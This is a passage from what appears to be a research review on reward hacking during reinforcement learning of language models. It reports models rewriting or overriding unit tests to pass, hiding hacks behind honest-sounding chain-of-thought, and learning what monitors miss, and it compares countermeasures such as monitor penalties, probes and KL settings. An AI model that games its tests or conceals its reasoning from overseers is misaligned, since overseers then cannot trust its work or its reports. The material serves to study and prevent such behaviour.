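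Task difficulty also matters. Lyu and colleagues repeated their runs on hard problems, which the starting model solved in about 17% of attempts, and on easy ones, which it solved in about 76%. Cheating occurred only on the hard problems. The vulnerable graders initially accepted about a fifth of answers on the hard problems and nearly two thirds on the easy ones. An accepted cheat therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

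In Prime Intellect's experiments, very easy tasks also encouraged cheating. The hidden word took over after 38 steps when the visible task was almost impossible, after 47 when it was trivial, and after 77 when the model could improve at it gradually. A difference in rewards explains the apparent conflict with Lyu and colleagues' result. Prime Intellect added a bonus for the hidden word, so a model that already did the task perfectly could still earn more by including the word. In most coding environments, a correct solution earns the full reward, so a model that can already solve the task gains nothing by cheating.

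Problem difficulty also affects how many hacks researchers count after a model has learned to cheat. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) sorted answers to LeetCode problems by Wong's method. In one set of trained models, the hacking rate was about 30 percentage points higher on the hardest third of problems than on the easiest third, yet the models tried to override the tests in 90–99% of answers at every difficulty level. On easy problems, more of these attempts came with a correct solution and so did not count as hacks. Two studies can therefore report different hacking rates for models that try to cheat equally often if one study uses harder problems.

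Earlier training probably explains some of the remaining differences between models. Llama3.1-8B resisted the contaminated data that made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheat, even though both went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining or post-training are the reason, but outsiders can't check this without Meta's and Alibaba's training data.

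Training settings can change the outcome even when the model and the loophole stay the same. Across the 325 runs in *SimHack* with Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, a model with a higher starting rate of hacking sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its rollouts hacked. This is compatible with the result from Lyu and colleagues, who compared loopholes competing within a single run under the same settings. *SimHack* compared runs that differed in learning rate, number of rollouts per problem and order of problems. Hacking took over sooner with more rollouts per problem and when the problems went from easy to hard.

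GRPO's arithmetic may explain why more rollouts per problem speed up hacking. At Wong's starting rate, a group of 64 rollouts contains at least one hacking attempt 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a group of 16. If that attempt is the only success in its group, its advantage is about 7.9 in the larger group and 3.9 in the smaller one. Researchers who want to see cheating early can therefore use larger groups and harder problems without changing the prompt, though this makes the training run less typical.

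Chance also has a large effect on when cheating starts. *SimHack* trained Qwen3-4B ten times with each of eight combinations of settings, and used five of the runs to predict the median onset of cheating in the other five. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average, even though runs with the same settings differed only in their random seed. A model that hasn't cheated by step 100 of a single run may be resistant, or it may start cheating later.

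## Following a run and trying to change its course

Cheating can begin early in a run, late or never, so researchers need records from the first step onwards to tell when it began. If they can also repeat the run with one thing altered, they can test what caused the cheating and whether a countermeasure would have prevented it.

### What to record at each step

The training software already computes the proxy reward. Researchers who planted the loophole can also compute each rollout's true reward, which they should log but keep out of training. In Wong's coding environment, an answer earned 0.5 for well-formed code and another 3 for passing the tests. Qwen3-4B solved about 12% of the test problems before training, which corresponds to an average reward of about 0.9. After training with the loophole, at least 93% of its answers would have passed, for an average of about 3.3, but only 14–21%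 were correct. Someone watching only the proxy reward would have seen it almost quadruple and thought the run a success.

A researcher tracking the hack rate needs two curves, one for successful hacks and one for attempts. The two rose together in Wong's runs, and anyone who logged only wrong answers that passed would have missed part of the early growth in hacking.

KL divergence is less useful as an alarm than it might seem. If Qwen3-4B goes from trying to overwrite the function in 0.09% of rollouts to doing so every time, the divergence over a whole answer must be at least

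$$\ln\frac{1}{0.0009}\approx 7.0$$

In a 500-token answer, that is an average of 0.014 per token, which ordinary learning could easily hide. The divergence also doesn't show whether the model has moved towards cheating or towards better solutions. It is most informative when compared with the same curve from a control run with the loophole closed. If the divergence jumps while both rewards fall, the training has probably collapsed.

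Rollouts take little storage. All the answers from one of Wong's full runs come to roughly 300 megabytes of text at most. Groups with longer rollouts may be able to save only a sample, and they should draw it at random at every step, because they can't know in advance which cheat they will want to look for.

Researchers also need to say how they define the start of hacking. Wong dates it to the step at which hacks outnumber correct solutions, while *SimHack* dates it to the step at which half of all rollouts hack. If the model solves 20% of the problems, a hack rate just above 20% meets Wong's definition, so the two definitions could give quite different steps.

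### Cheating that fades and returns

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Rui Wu and Ruixiang Tang describe a less regular pattern. They trained Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode problems and gave them write access to the test function. They chose these models because both came out before RLVR was a standard part of post-training, so any cheating was unlikely to be left over from earlier reinforcement learning. The runs went through three phases:

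- In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests. Most of them failed, because the models wrote real checks that their own solutions didn't pass.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models turned to solving the problems honestly, but seldom succeeded.
- After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that checked nothing. These hacks soon dominated the run.

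The pattern appeared with all five random seeds in both models. Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but the models may simply have been writing tests for their own code, as programmers do. A model trying to cheat would have had little reason to include a check that its answer could fail. If so, cheating began at step 25 rather than resuming then. Researchers could test this by stating in the prompt that the environment supplies the tests and seeing whether the first phase disappears.

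Wu and Tang suspected that the models turned to hacking because solving problems honestly earned too little reward. They first repeated the training on easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly to the end, while Llama, which still solved fewer, went back to hacking. This changed the problems as well as the reward, so they also trained on the easier problems with a limit on how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, out of 256 rollouts per step, both models turned to hacking sooner. This is good evidence of a cause, because the tasks, the loophole and the starting model stayed the same, and it could not have been obtained from a finished model.

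In the UK AI Security Institute's longer runs, the reward fell almost to zero before hacking returned. These runs probably resemble Wu and Tang's only superficially. Wu and Tang's models gave up a form of test rewriting that had hardly ever earned reward, which is what GRPO should produce. The institute's models stopped using a hack that was working. Scarce reward for honest solutions can't explain why a model would stop doing what earns the most reward, so training instability is the more likely explanation.

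The institute, or anyone with similar runs, could investigate the fall by restarting training from a checkpoint just before it. If the fall disappears with a lower learning rate or a different random seed, instability is the likely cause. If it recurs, the rollouts from the low point could help explain it. Gibberish would suggest that the model had collapsed, while honest but unsuccessful attempts would suggest that it was really hacking less.

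### Dating the change from the logs

In most real environments nobody knows the true reward of each rollout, so researchers have to find where hacking starts from the rollouts themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an AI agent can do this. In their environment, CHERRL, a language model rather than a verifier scores each answer against written criteria, and another grader adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a planted feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout.

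Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one on following instructions and one on health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The average gap between scores with and without the bonus shows how much the model exploits it. For example, a gap of 0.25 means that half the answers contain the feature.

The researchers dated the onset to the first step at which this gap and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers had each passed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. In five runs, the earliest and latest results were at most 46 steps apart. For the layout feature they were 142 steps apart, so even someone with complete information could only say that this habit began between steps 301 and 443.

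The agent had much less information. It saw the prompts, answers, step numbers, combined scores and grading criteria, but not the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, counted how often the suspected feature appeared, and narrowed down the step at which it had spread. The best version was off by 20 steps on average, and four of its six estimates fell within the ranges the thresholds gave.

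Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, was off by 46 steps on average when it ran on an Opus model, mainly because it dated the layout habit to step 121. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, missed the hacking in three runs.

An agent like this could save researchers a lot of reading. But all six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would report hacking in a run without any. The planted features also leave obvious signs in the text, and a program that passes weak tests with a subtly wrong method would be harder to find.

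CHERRL also shows that a model can lose ability while its training score rises. On a separate test of instruction following, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus, and 23.7 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Some of the damage is visible only by comparison with a control run. The model that learned to use particular words in its health answers improved from 42.8 to 44.4 on a health benchmark, but a model trained without the bonus reached 47.4.

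### Measuring what makes a behaviour spread

The six habits took hold at very different times. Self-praise took more than 450 steps on both datasets, while blessing phrases had taken over the health answers by step 68. Wang and colleagues think the difference depends on whether a feature tends to occur in good answers from the start. If it does, training reinforces it along with those answers, even before the model has learned to exploit the bonus.

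They measured this tendency in the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer does. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, with a ratio of 0.53 on one dataset and 0.57 on the other. The three habits with ratios above 0.9 had all taken hold by step 116. There were only six runs, but the order is nearly what the explanation predicts.

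*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) expresses the same idea with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes in a population. Here the population consists of all the answers a model might give. Let $z$ be the amount of the trait in an answer, and $w$ the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average amount of the trait is

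$$\Delta\bar z=\text{Cov}(w,z)+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

with both terms averaged over the answers of the model before the update. The covariance term, called selection, is positive if the update favours answers that have the trait. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the trait within the same answer. It is zero for anything a reader can see in the text, because the text stays the same. It matters for traits defined by the model's activations, since an update changes the activations that a given text produces.

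Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its answers, and long comments appear in 80% of the cheating answers and 30% of the others. Long comments then appear in 35% of all answers. If an update raises the share of cheating answers from 10% to 15%, the share with long comments rises to 37.5%, even though the reward does not favour them.

The experiment trained a model with GRPO on school arithmetic and followed three features of its activations. At the start, one was positively correlated with reward, one negatively, and one hardly at all. The equation accurately accounted for the observed changes, but in its exact form it is true by definition, so a good fit mainly shows that the measurements were sound. The more interesting result is that a feature's initial correlation with reward indicated whether selection would strengthen or weaken it, although it didn't reliably predict by how much.

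On December 3, 2026, Apollo Research published a framework with a similar purpose, Trait Selection Decomposition, which it developed with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research (*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, 2026). The framework analyses how common a trait is at a given point in training and measures the training pressures that make it more or less common. The researchers verified it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They hope to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can remove the cause instead of suppressing the result.

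If a model edits test files more often because the verifier rewards those edits, closing the loophole should stop the increase. If test editing instead increases because it goes along with some other behaviour that earns reward, the increase could continue after the loophole is closed.

### Penalising cheats or discarding them

Wong used her environment to test countermeasures during training. A monitor flagged suspected hacks, and the software either penalised the flagged rollouts or discarded them before the update. The penalty was 3, which cancelled the reward for passing the tests. She compared several monitors, training three runs of 200 steps for each combination of monitor and countermeasure. The monitors included one with perfect information, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations), and a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

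| Monitor | Penalise flagged rollouts | Discard flagged rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% hacking after training | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | 0% hacking | One run of three learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No run above 20% hacking | Two runs of three learned to hack |

Without a countermeasure, the models hacked in about 79% of answers, so even a mediocre monitor could help. Penalising hacks worked better than discarding them. A penalised hack earns no more than an ordinary wrong answer, so it has a negative advantage whenever another rollout in its group solves the problem, while a discarded hack has no effect on the update. The perfect monitor did not flag correct answers that overwrote the test function, so training continued to reinforce them. This probably explains the slow rise in hacking when the software only discarded hacks.

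Discarding has one advantage over a penalty, because honest work that the monitor wrongly flags is only removed from the batch, not discouraged. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with discarding solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with a penalty. With a perfect monitor, models trained with either method programmed better than models trained without the loophole, which Wong didn't expect and couldn't explain.

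She also degraded the perfect monitor by reversing some of its verdicts at random. With 90% accuracy and penalties, one run of three still learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. In that run a hack earned

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$$

on average, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer. Wong calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the hack's average reward to −0.1. But it would also have punished wrongly flagged honest answers more severely.

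Most runs either avoided hacking almost entirely or ended with a hacking rate of 40–60%. An average over three seeds can therefore be misleading, because an average of 15%, for example, may not be close to the rate in any of the runs.

The last countermeasure, inoculation prompting, needs no monitor. During training, the prompt tells the model that hacking is wanted or acceptable, and researchers remove this text when they test the model. They hope the model learns to hack only when told to. Results varied widely across Wong's runs. Some had low hacking rates without the prompt, while in others the model had learned to hack almost completely. The prompt that protected best described the loophole, but it also reduced coding performance the most. Developers also can't describe a loophole they don't yet know about.

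### Repeating the tests with ten seeds

No hacking occurred in the three runs that used the probe, but with so few runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) therefore used ten seeds for each condition and doubled the coding runs to 400 steps. At the earlier project's prices, one condition in the coding environment would cost about $820.

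In most runs with a penalty from a probe or a language model judge, the model now learned to hack. The models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the original Qwen3-4B, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both groups solved fewer than models trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues also count a run as hacked if the model's answers degenerate and its success rate falls below half the original, so their figures include a few runs that failed in this way instead.

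Besides using more seeds, the new study trained its standard probe on other datasets, as a developer who didn't know the loophole would have to. Wong had trained the earlier probe on hacks from the same coding problems. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from three of their own hacked runs, it again suppressed hacking well, both with seven new seeds and in repeats of the three runs, none of which hacked. The earlier result may therefore be sound, but it applies to developers who have already seen the cheat they want to prevent.

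A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. A perfect monitor with 10% or 30% of its verdicts reversed at random did at least as well as probes and judges of equal or higher accuracy. The result at 70% accuracy is surprising because hacking still has the higher average reward. If the model solves 35% of problems, as it typically did when hacking took off, the average reward is 1.4 for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt. The likely reason is that random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. Probes and judges make the same mistakes repeatedly, and their accuracy can fall as training continues.

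The arithmetic also helps to explain why easier problems reduced hacking, with or without a monitor. With a 90% accurate monitor, an honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average at the same success rate, and a hack earns 0.8. But GRPO compares rollouts for the same problem. On a problem the model can't solve, an honest attempt earns only 0.2 on average, because the monitor wrongly penalises one in ten honest attempts, so hacking earns more.

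Wong and colleagues also found that frequent or heavy penalties from a monitor suppressed hacking better, but gave the model more opportunity to learn what the monitor overlooks. A developer therefore can't simply raise the penalty until the hacking stops.

They then applied these lessons to two environments that involve no code. In one, the model answers patients' questions, half of which suggest a wrong diagnosis, and it earns partial credit for agreeing with the patient. In the other, it writes short biographies and can earn more by inventing facts. With carefully designed monitors, hacking in some conditions fell to its level before training. The abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, gave a more optimistic result, a fall from 70–100% to 0% across seeds. The November version's wording is safer to rely on.

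### Changing how the model represents the task

Other remedies from 2026 act on the model's internal computation. Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed mainly in whether the speaker was taking a shortcut, and used 60 of them to find a corresponding direction in the model's activations. None of the sentences was about programming. During training, they reduced the reward of any rollout that scored above its group's average in this direction. If $z$ is the standardised score and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, the more successful version multiplies the reward by

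$$1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)$$

whenever $z$ is positive. Hacking in Phi-4-mini fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and in Llama from 78.9% to 15.1%. It fell from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B. A penalty from Claude Haiku 4.5, which they tested on the first two models, brought the rates to 31.6% and 23.6%. Wu and Tang give one figure for each model and method, so the advantage over the judge might be due to chance.

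Wu and Tang describe the method as a discount, but their setting of $\alpha=2$ makes it harsher than that. For any positive $z$, $\sigma(z)$ is above 0.5, so the factor is negative and the model loses reward for a successful hack with a high score. With $\alpha=1$, a hack still earned some reward, and Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0%. The description is also puzzling because it places the measurement at the last token of the prompt, where all rollouts for a task have identical activations and so would have identical scores. Anyone repeating the experiment should first establish which token Wu and Tang used.

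*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to the tokens of its prompt. It adds a KL penalty that keeps these close to the reference model's, while leaving the answer free to change. On three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% in standard training, and accuracy was as good or better. The method doesn't need a detector, so if this holds up elsewhere, it would be especially useful against loopholes that nobody has noticed.

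In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) still use a monitor to detect reward hacks but don't penalise them. Their method, GRAFT, confines the weight changes from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This deletion can also remove hacks the monitor missed, perhaps because the model had stored both kinds in the same parameters. So far they have tried GRAFT only with small models and simple monitors.

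## Reading the model's written reasoning during training

A model's chain of thought can reveal things that its code can't, such as whether the model overwrote a test function on purpose or because it misread the prompt. With an open model, outside groups can save the full reasoning from every step of a run. They can also delete or change the reasoning and have the same checkpoint continue from there. Commercial services usually hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

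The main earlier result came from inside OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) followed a model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini during training. A monitor caught 95% of the instances of two widespread hacks when it could read the model's reasoning, but only 60% when it saw just the actions and outputs. When they trained a weaker model to avoid triggering such a monitor, it hacked less but still often, and its reasoning no longer revealed the hacks.

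Researchers who run their own training also know whether the reward depended on the reasoning. For closed models, they rely on the companies to tell them. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought (CoT) of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. Another Redwood post, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, reports that OpenAI made a similar mistake by letting the models that graded rollouts see the reasoning in some of its training.

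### Cheating behind honest reasoning

In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom published *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. They call reasoning unfaithful if it doesn't match the output, for example when the model reasons about solving a problem and then hacks the tests. While reading rollouts from their March replication of Anthropic's work, they had noticed that a run with a KL penalty produced unfaithful reasoning and a run without one did not.

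The follow-up used coding problems that the model could solve less than 2% of the time. The system prompt described the available hacks and included a request not to use them. The model earned 4 points for passing the tests and a smaller reward for putting its reasoning in the right format. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

The team trained Olmo 3 32B with three random seeds, changing only the KL penalty. The model learned to hack with and without the penalty, but its reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty set to $\beta=0.02$. Qwen2.5-32B, trained with the same settings, often reasoned unfaithfully even without the penalty, and did so in nearly 100% of rollouts with it.

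A language model judged whether reasoning and output matched. The post doesn't compare these judgements with human ones, so the exact rates are uncertain. The difference between conditions is more reliable, because the same judge scored both. Researchers also need to make sure a monitor reads everything the model writes, because the institute's gpt-oss models had learned to write two blocks of reasoning in a row and to describe the hack in only one.

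### How a small penalty could have this effect

Golechha and colleagues propose an explanation that has four steps:

1. The prompt describes the hacks, and the same ones work on every problem. The model can write a hack into its code without working anything out first.
2. A successful hack earns the same reward whether the reasoning mentions it or discusses an honest solution. The reward therefore doesn't favour either kind of reasoning.
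3. The KL penalty does favour one kind, because the reference model usually reasons about solving the problem.
4. Training pulls the reasoning back towards that honest-sounding text. In the code, the reward for passing the tests is strong enough to keep the hack in place.

On average, the penalty acts like an additional reward for each token,

$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Suppose the reference model would start a sentence about the hack 1% of the time, and the model being trained now does so 50% of the time. With $\beta=0.02$, the penalty on the first token of that sentence is about 0.08. The penalty made up only 2–3% of the total loss in the institute's runs, but even a small one can shape the reasoning if the reward doesn't counteract it.

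The penalty also applies to the code, and a hack is a less likely continuation of honest reasoning than of reasoning about the hack. A commenter on the post pointed out that hiding the hack therefore lowers the total penalty only if it reduces the penalty on the reasoning by more than it increases the penalty on the code. The commenter thought this likely from the institute's measurements, which show much less divergence in the reasoning when it is unfaithful, as the explanation predicts. But reasoning that resembles the reference model's has a low divergence whatever the cause, so the measurements can't establish that the penalty was responsible.

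The explanation leads to different predictions for different conditions:

| Can the model hack without reasoning about it? | KL penalty | Expected reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No | With or without | Describes the hack |
| Yes | With | Describes honest work |
| Yes | Without | Describes the hack by default, but may drift |

Many hacks probably require no written reasoning. When Golechha and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini tasks with known exploits, the models could almost always produce the exploit without reasoning first. The first row is harder to assess from the institute's training runs because all the hacks in those runs were easy.

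One of two remedies the team tried was to apply the KL penalty only to the code, which cut unfaithfulness roughly in half. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning causes part of the unfaithfulness. The rest may remain because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the code, so a penalty on the code may still influence the reasoning. The model may also have kept an old habit of writing about honest solutions.

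The second remedy subtracted 0.5 points when the judge found a mismatch between reasoning and output. The reasoning became faithful, even though a successful hack still earned 4 points. GRPO's normalization may explain why such a small deduction was enough. If every rollout in a group hacks successfully and half of them hide it, the rewards differ by only 0.5, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the advantages +1 and −1.

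This remedy makes the model disclose its hacks but doesn't stop it from hacking. The institute's judge penalised reasoning that concealed a hack, whereas the monitor in the training that Baker and colleagues warned about penalised reasoning that revealed one. But the reward now depends on the reasoning, so the model could learn to satisfy the judge in ways that make its reasoning less informative. Golechha and colleagues don't know whether this would happen.

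Leaving out the KL penalty is simpler, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo did so. According to Golechha and colleagues, DeepSeek and Kimi use a KL penalty or something similar, and it isn't publicly known whether the leading American laboratories do.

### Memorised hacks and old habits

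Memorisation could also explain the mismatch. A model that has used the same few hacks thousands of times might add one to its code regardless of its reasoning. One reader tested this on a checkpoint from the institute's March work by deleting all the reasoning and having the model continue. The model hacked in all 20 attempts, so its true rate without reasoning is probably at least 86%. It did badly on the problems but still wrote the hack correctly.

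*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes three properties of reasoning that help to interpret this test. Reasoning is sufficient if it contains enough information to predict the answer, complete if the prompt adds no further information about the answer, and necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. Researchers have to alter the reasoning to establish necessity, so reading transcripts isn't enough. In the reader's test, the reasoning was necessary for a real attempt at the problem but not for the hack.

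The result fits both memorisation and the first step of the institute's explanation, and both could be true. Memorisation can explain why the model doesn't need to mention the hack, and the KL penalty can explain why it stops mentioning it. Researchers could repeat the test on models trained without the penalty. If those models also hack when their reasoning is removed, but normally describe the hack, memorisation alone can't explain why the models trained with the penalty don't mention it.

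There is stronger evidence that habit matters. Qwen's reasoning was already often unfaithful without the penalty, perhaps, as Golechha and colleagues suggest, because earlier fine-tuning had taught it to reason correctly about such problems. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, using a training objective with no KL term. They deliberately rewarded the wrong behaviour on three tasks:

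- The prompt set a word limit, but the model earned the reward only by exceeding it.
- The model compared two answers that people liked equally, and earned more for preferring the one from Gemini to the one from Claude.
- The model wrote code and earned the reward only if it passed at least one test and failed at least one.

Control models saw the same prompts but received the correct reward. By the end of training, 87% of answers from the models with the wrong reward counted as hacks, compared with 5% of answers from the controls. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the first task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the word limit, even when the answer was three times too long. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

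These results don't fit the last row of the table. A KL penalty made Olmo's reasoning less faithful, but reasoning can also be uninformative without one. The comparison isn't exact, because Yan and Hewitt's models didn't have to write a particular exploit. A model can gradually become more long-winded without any plan that would show up in its reasoning.

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. After the first run, another language model compared rollouts with high and low rewards and described what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained the original model again. They included this description in the prompt for half of the rollouts, but removed it when updating the weights. The monitor now caught 85% of hacks but also raised more false alarms, including on correctly trained models. This method could help a developer find a faulty reward, but it is less useful in a study of reward-seeking,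 because the training teaches the model to write about its reward.

Jia and colleagues avoided rewarding particular reasoning. They trained Gemma 3 models to repair code, using visible tests that a model could pass by storing the expected answers in a table. Ordinary training could produce reasoning that analysed the bug, followed by code that only looked up the answers. The team kept the same reward but changed how the software updated the weights, for example by preventing the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during the update. This made the hacks more visible in the reasoning.

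### Does faithful reasoning lead to more misalignment?

Golechha and colleagues also tested their trained models for misbehaviour outside the coding tasks. Models that reasoned openly about their hacks had a significantly higher misalignment rate than the model that hid them. The team suggests that a model may absorb bad behaviour more deeply by reasoning about it, while a model with unfaithful reasoning may only have memorised a few hacks. If so, training that makes hacking easier to detect could also make the hacking more harmful.

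Part of the comparison supports this interpretation. The unfaithful model had a lower rate than both the model trained without a KL penalty and the one trained with a KL penalty plus a deduction for unfaithful reasoning. So the KL penalty alone can't explain the lower rate by keeping the unfaithful model closer to its starting point.

The evidence is still weak. The post gives no sample sizes for the misalignment tests, so readers can't judge how much of the difference might be chance. The deduction also encouraged the model to write openly about cheating, which could itself have affected later behaviour. A model that states its intentions is also easier to recognise as misaligned if the grader can read its reasoning.

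The institute's March results don't show the same pattern for Olmo 3 7B. A KL penalty made that model's reasoning much less faithful, but its overall misalignment score was 4.3% with the penalty and 4.0% without it. The link is still a hypothesis, which researchers could test with several new runs per condition and a grader that sees only the model's actions.

### When the reasoning becomes hard to read

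Reasoning can also become less useful because its language changes. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the distance between a model's output and what people would write:

$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $\pi$ is the model, and $P_{\text{HL}}$ is the distribution of human reasoning and answers. They prove three theorems:

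- Under RLVR, drift has no upper limit. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning can become arbitrarily strange without lowering it.
- Under supervised fine-tuning, drift has a finite limit, because training keeps the model close to a fixed set of examples.
- For any limit on drift under RLVR, a looser limit allows a higher maximum reward.

The proof of the first theorem constructs a model that writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then gives the right answer. This shows that RLVR permits such a model, but an actual training run may never come close to producing one.

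Sullivan and Koller take the third theorem to mean that developers can't keep reasoning legible without giving up performance. This goes too far, because their definition of drift also counts changes in the answer. Suppose people answer a two-choice question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the same reasoning as they do. If the model is right 99% of the time, its drift is 0.14. At 99.9999% accuracy the drift is 1.06, and at 100% it is infinite.

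Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that on problems people usually get wrong, human-like reasoning followed by correct answers would mean the words had changed meaning. But a model could also write correct reasoning in plain English, which would count as drift because people would rarely have written it, even though they could still read it.

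They trained base versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on school arithmetic problems. Each model was trained with RLVR and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, using five seeds per method, for 30 runs in all. To measure legibility, they cut off the reasoning at ten points and had three other small models guess the answer from each fragment, without seeing the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

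| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility, RLVR minus fine-tuning | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

RLVR produced less legible reasoning than fine-tuning in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen. Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop writing after its answer, whereas the other two had to learn something new. With only three models, other differences between them could explain the result just as well.

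Fine-tuning is also an imperfect baseline because it taught the models to imitate well-written solutions, which may have made their reasoning easier to follow than before. The table therefore doesn't show that RLVR made the reasoning less legible than it was at the start. The models were also too small to produce the kind of gibberish that METR, an independent evaluator, found in GPT-5's reasoning.

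Llama and Gemma models trained by RLVR with different seeds were also worse than their fine-tuned counterparts at following each other's reasoning. If this holds for larger models, a copy trained on the same tasks may not be a reliable monitor. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested whether limiting drift reduces reward in practice. A KL penalty is one way to limit drift, but the institute's results suggest that the reasoning could then be misleading even if it is readable.

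### What written reasoning can prove

If a model writes that it will replace the tests because the problem is too hard, and then does so, researchers have good evidence that it recognised the exploit and didn't misread the prompt. They still don't know whether it needed the reasoning to hack, but they can find out for a particular checkpoint by deleting or replacing the reasoning and sampling the answer again.

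When the reasoning doesn't mention a hack, the model may have worked honestly, come across the exploit by accident, memorised it, or learned to write about something else. Training logs can therefore give a false impression of progress. Suppose that early in a run a model hacks in 20% of rollouts and admits it in 90% of those. Later it hacks in 87% and admits it in 18% of those, which are the averages Yan and Hewitt found. The share of rollouts with an admitted hack falls from 18% to 16%, while actual hacking more than quadruples.

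A good result early in training also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will stay informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two models for 800 steps, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They added hints to test questions and measured how well a monitor could tell from the reasoning whether a hint had affected the answer. Their score is the share of affected answers that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of unaffected answers that it leaves unflagged.

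Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps. With mathematics data alone, the score rose by up to 0.11 in that period and then fell 0.04 below its peak. With a mixture of mathematics, code, science and instruction following, it rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. Better task performance didn't reliably come with more informative reasoning.

Researchers should therefore identify hacks from files or test results at every checkpoint and count how many are disclosed in the reasoning. If they use a KL penalty, they should log it separately for reasoning and code. If the divergence is low in the reasoning but rising in the code, they have good reason to read those rollouts and repeat the deletion test.

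## Testing whether cheating spreads to other misconduct

A model that has learned to fake test results is a problem for anyone who relies on its code. It would be much worse if the same training also made the model deceive users or work against the people overseeing it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this can happen. Outside groups have since repeated the experiment with open models, with results ranging from a clear effect to none.

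### From insecure code to faked tests

Betley and colleagues set the precedent in 2025 with an experiment that used supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. Their models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned on ordinary test questions, and 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

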